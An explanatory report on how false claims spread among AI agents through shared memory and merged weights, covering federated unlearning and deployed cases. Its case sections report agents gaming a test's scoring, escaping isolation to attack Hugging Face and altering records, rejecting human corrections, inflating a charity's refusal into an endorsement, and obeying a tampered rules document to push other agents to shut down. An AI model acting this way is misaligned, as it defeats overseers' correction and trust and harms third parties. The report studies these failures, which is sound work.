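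The proposal also limits how much agreement among agents can change a belief. Before other agents' opinions can have any effect, a gate checks whether their sources are independent, how much evidence supports them, whether the agents seem to be coordinating, and whether the agreement extends beyond one cluster of agents. These are the right things to check, but the system still needs a way to tell which sources are independent. In the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, rewording and false labels defeated simpler attempts to do this.

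The Liverpool team reports early results from a prototype. On 1,013 cases of deception involving text and images, it reduced the rate of unsafe outcomes from 68 to 8 per cent and wrongly blocked 1 per cent of harmless cases. In 400 tests of attacks on agents' tools and memory, agents without protection chose a harmful tool 26 times (6.5 per cent). The prototype stopped all 26 and still allowed every safe tool.

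Both results measure whether the prototype can block something harmful. They don't show whether it can withdraw a belief later or how well the gate recognises independent agreement. But the evidence records could help with removal. If a source proves unreliable, an operator could use them to find every belief that rests on it, provided the records are complete.

### Removing a contribution from trained weights

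Removing one agent's contribution is harder when agents have merged their network weights. There is no entry to delete, and the contribution affects what the other agents learn afterwards.

Suppose five agents train a model with a single weight, starting at 0. Four honest agents have data that fit a value of 1, and in each round, each sends a change that would move the weight halfway to 1. In round one they each send +0.5, but agent 5 sends +5. The average change is 7/5, so the weight becomes 1.4. Agent 5 then leaves. In round two, the others move the weight halfway from 1.4 to 1, which gives 1.2.

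Without agent 5, the weight would have been 0.5 after round one, so agent 5 raised it by 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 from the current weight gives 0.3. But if the four honest agents had trained alone from the start, the weight would have gone from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75. The subtraction removes too much because the honest agents had already corrected part of the error in round two.

Retraining from scratch without agent 5 gives the right result but can take a lot of computation. Federated unlearning is meant to get close to that result with less. *FedCARE* (2026) removed one participant's contribution from a model that classifies small photographs. The model was then right 78.52 per cent of the time, compared with 78.63 per cent for a model retrained without that participant.

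Two models can have similar accuracy and still differ in what they retain, so researchers also use other tests to check that a contribution is gone. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026) simulates a participant whose training labels are wrong and measures how well the model still predicts that participant's data after removal. A low score suggests that the model has forgotten that data. The paper's removal method has a setting that trades stronger forgetting against keeping more of what the model learned from the other participants. *Forgetting to Witness* (2026) uses a second network to try to regenerate the deleted data from the model. If the result closely resembles the original data, the removal has failed.

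Removal is also possible when agents exchange updates without a central server. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) compares its method with retraining and finds that a retrained model takes several rounds to recover its accuracy after each deletion.

With some simpler models, the server can subtract a contribution exactly because it keeps running totals of what participants contribute. However, *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) shows that a participant who receives the updated model after each change can recover a deleted contribution. Submitting it again reverses the deletion. A server that allows removal therefore also needs an admission policy that rejects deleted material when it is resubmitted.

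Most of these experiments use image classifiers, so they provide little evidence of how well the methods would work on world models. Agents also train policies in a world model's imagined rollouts, and correcting the shared model won't change those policies until the agents retrain them.

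## What has been seen in deployed systems?

Reports from deployed systems show that false claims spread among agents, but not how often. To calculate a rate, someone would have to count the false claims agents wrote and the times other agents read and adopted them. The reports also lack a comparison group, such as the same agents doing the same work without sharing, so they can't show whether sharing caused more errors than it prevented.

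The published cases are also a selective sample, because a false note that a teammate ignored is less likely to be reported, and companies may keep their own failures private. The Decoder's article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation, has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users didn't want, escaped from a test environment or made up results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. Until they do, any list will include only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to disclose.

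The cases also differ in how far a false claim got. A false claim can spread through a store that many agents can read, but there is evidence that it did only if at least a second agent received it. The harm usually starts when that agent adopts the claim.

### Tencent's Team Memory

In August 2026, the Chinese technology company Tencent released a beta version of Team Memory, which gives a team's agents a common store. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, describes four kinds of content:

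- facts, preferences and decisions from past conversations;
- procedures that agents have learned from completed work;
- linked pages made from documents;
- an index of a codebase that shows which parts depend on which.

New entries are private until somebody shares them. The owner can share an entry with the whole team, with selected people and agents, or with a single agent. Procedures are also reviewed before being shared.

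Tencent's documentation covers each entry's owner, valid version and status. But Kerner found no process for correcting or retiring a fact that other agents have already used, or for settling a disagreement between two agents' memories. Users asked about both problems within hours of the launch.

Errors could spread this way, but Kerner reports no case of a false entry misleading a team. Cisco's MemoryTrap research likewise identified a weakness, not a case of errors actually spreading.

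Kerner also cites a June 2026 survey by VentureBeat in which 57 per cent of companies had traced a confidently wrong answer from an agent to missing or inconsistent context. The figure is a share of companies, so it doesn't show what proportion of answers were wrong. Missing context is also a different problem from a false entry in a shared store.

### A decision recorded under the wrong name

*The decision was mine, except I never made it* (Ward, 2026) describes a false entry that did affect a later agent. Ward's agents save documents in a common store for future agents to read. While watching one agent's reasoning, Ward saw it mention that he had decided the work should be done a certain way. He had made no such decision and wanted the opposite.

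The agent couldn't say where the decision came from. Ward concluded that an earlier agent had written it into a document. He told the agent what he wanted, and it corrected the document. He says this has happened a few times, and suspects it comes from the way models describe joint work, with phrases such as "we decided" and "you approved".

The entry named the wrong source, which made the error harder to catch because agents tend to accept a decision that seems to come from the person in charge. Ward's account is one person's recollection, and he noticed the error only because he happened to be watching. He can't tell how many similar entries he missed.

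### How a refusal became an endorsement

AI Village is a long-running project in which agents built on different models pursue common goals, such as raising money for charity. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The project began with four agents and now has 27, which run for eight hours a day. Each has its own computer and memory file, and they communicate through a group chat, email and online documents.

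After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. A conclusion such as "I checked the document thoroughly" can stay in the file through several summaries after the reasons and doubts behind it are gone. An agent can compare such a claim with its action log during the session, but later it usually accepts the claim as true.

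One false claim grew during a project to reduce global poverty:

1. The agents built a website that helped people check whether they qualified for benefits, and offered it to charities.
2. The charity Heifer International sent a polite refusal, which was probably automated.
3. The agents treated the reply as proof that their website was useful.
4. They recorded this "proof" in memory as something to mention in all future messages to charities.
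5. By the end of the project, agents were telling people that Heifer's teams used the website to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries, and that it had cut screening time by 90 per cent.

In this documented case, the claim passed through memory into later work and grew along the way. With a link to the original email, any agent could have seen that Heifer had said no. Kozobarich doesn't report how many agents repeated the claim or whether any questioned it.

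### When the agents rejected corrections

The people who ran AI Village tried to correct some of the agents' false beliefs, with mixed results. In one case, the agents invented a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents interpreted this as an attempt to make them doubt their own experience. They took the logs of their search as evidence that the document existed. An agent later wrote a history of the project that praised the group for trusting its collective experience over what the people in charge had said.

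Another case arose in a game where agents voted out suspected saboteurs. The group voted out an agent called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day, an administrator confirmed that the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that Claude Code had falsely claimed technical problems.

A false denial also led some agents to doubt a true record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced timestamped logs of the message, but some agents couldn't find it and began to doubt the evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, which had been the first to notice the admission, apologised for spreading unverified information. This happened in a game that rewards deception, so such confusion may be less likely in ordinary work.

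According to Kozobarich, agents in the Village usually accept people's corrections without trouble, so these cases are exceptions. She also describes agents writing guides and lists of lessons that nobody reads again. Neither errors nor corrections in an unread guide have any effect.

### Twenty researchers test six agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory, control of their own virtual computers and access to a chat service. For two weeks, 20 researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them fail. The cases about sharing involve useful knowledge, a warning, a corrupted document and a false accusation. None traces a false fact all the way from one agent into another's beliefs.

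In the most useful exchange, an agent called Doug taught another, Mira, how to download research papers. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's computer had no browser and the website blocked its requests. Mira reported what had gone wrong, and Doug suggested another address, which worked. The first instructions were right for Doug's computer, but Doug hadn't said which computers they applied to. The error did little damage because Mira tried the instructions at once and could see that they had failed.

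A researcher also asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira agreed. When they discussed the requests, Doug argued that the researcher was probing their systems, and Mira decided to refuse such requests in future. This change was apparently for the better, but an unfounded suspicion could spread between agents in the same way.

The corrupted document began as a set of rules that a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to write with him. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit it. He added special days on which agents had to behave in unusual ways. Ash followed the new rules and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to an agent called Jarvis, although no researcher had asked it to. Shapira and colleagues don't report that Jarvis obeyed the rules, so this case is evidence only that the document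 reached a second agent.

In another test, a researcher pretended to be Ash's owner and falsely told it that a certain person was planning violence. Ash followed an instruction to warn all its email contacts, and within minutes several people in the study asked about the message. The recipients known to have reacted were people rather than agents.

Agents can also agree on a true conclusion for a bad reason. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both correctly rejected the claim. But they checked it by asking the chat account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes. They treated their agreement as extra assurance, even though both had relied on the same account.

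Shapira and colleagues describe their tests as simple and not robust, and they did not record every failed attempt. The published cases therefore prove that these things can happen, but they can't be used to calculate a meaningful success rate for the attacks.

### What 1,200 OpenAI agents told each other

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the messages and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

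The agents were taking a hacking test that required them to solve each task using a specified weakness. Some tasks were impossible, so agents began looking for other ways to get a passing score. They pooled many conclusions as they worked.

| Shared conclusion | Was it right? | What the agents did with it |
|---|---|---|
| The expected answers can be worked out without solving the tasks | Yes | A second agent confirmed it against a real answer |
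| The scoring program will reject answers obtained this way | No, as far as METR knows | They kept believing it throughout the period studied |
| Memory errors cause the agents' computers to reset | Apparently not | They reported counterexamples and lost interest in the idea |
| The next resets will come at a certain time | No | Other agents quickly refuted it |
| Later resets will come at regular intervals | No | Some agents hurried their plans because of it |
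| An automatic alert shows that scoring has begun | Not in several early cases | Agents that had set off the alert themselves apologised and explained |

The mistake about scoring had the largest effect. The agents had read the test's published description and concluded that a program would check how they had obtained each answer. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get round the check. METR believes that they spent most of the day or so before the attack on Hugging Face doing this, and that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

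It is harder to tell how the false belief spread. The agent that started the main exchange passed it to a successor in its notes, and the successor then directed hundreds of other agents. But agents could also have reached the same conclusion by reading the published description themselves. In that case, their agreement came from a shared source and added almost nothing to the evidence.

Some errors probably lasted longer than others partly because agents got less feedback on them. An agent could see that a predicted reset had not happened, or realise that it had set off its own alert. But it could test the belief about scoring only by submitting an answer, and it normally shut down before it could report the result, so the agents lacked that evidence however much they discussed the belief.

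Agents also had trouble telling who had sent a message, because anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, which let readers check that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents published the keys needed for these checks, and they sent 429 signed messages in the period studied. At least one reader appears to have trusted a signature without checking it. Even a valid signature shows only who sent a claim, not whether the claim is true.

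The evidence has important gaps. METR had too much material for people to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, which it found made mistakes. It also couldn't run the main model involved in the incident. The agents in the incident had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the records, although all the alterations METR found were small tests. The table therefore gives examples of what happened to shared conclusions, but can't show what proportion of all false claims the agents corrected.

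### One software release in 3,067 vehicles

When a fleet runs copies of the same driving software, an error can reach every vehicle without any messages between them. In 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses. The company's explanation is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

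The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, it sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop sign extended.

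Waymo doesn't say in the filing whether the software learned the new prediction method from data, but the method did part of what a world model does. The feature for keeping out of the way had caused no known problem of this kind until the predictions it depended on changed.

The Waymo fault was a common-mode failure because all 3,067 vehicles had it. They didn't all fail at once, because the fault mattered only when a car met a stopped school bus and misjudged the situation. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

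School districts have also counted cases. In Austin, Texas, cameras on buses recorded the cars, and Good Morning America reported that the district had counted at least 19 cases since the school year began in August. Atlanta's schools reported six, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. These totals may include cases with other causes, and they don't give a failure rate because they leave out the stopped buses for which Waymo's cars waited correctly. Waymo says it reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the filing doesn't give the figures needed for a comparison.

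The dates show how quickly a single correction can reach a fleet.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet gets the August release |
| 22 September | First known incident |
| October | Engineers identify the fault and develop a correction |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send the correction without waiting for its next regular release |
| 5–17 November | All affected vehicles receive it |
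| 10 December | Waymo files the recall with the regulator |

The correction reached all 3,067 vehicles in 12 days, but the first update came 44 days after the first known incident, so finding the fault and preparing the correction took longer than distributing it. Meanwhile, NHTSA, the regulator, opened its own investigation on 17 October after media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

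A correction sent to every vehicle may not work. According to Government Technology, Austin's school district complained that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". However, the last citation that Waymo linked to the fault dates from 14 November, three days before the final vehicles received the correction. This is limited evidence that the update solved the problem, because Waymo itself determined which citations were related.

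Upgrading a system doesn't necessarily remove shared weaknesses either. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to an impassable flooded stretch of road. The recall that followed covered the fifth and sixth generations of the company's driving system, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).
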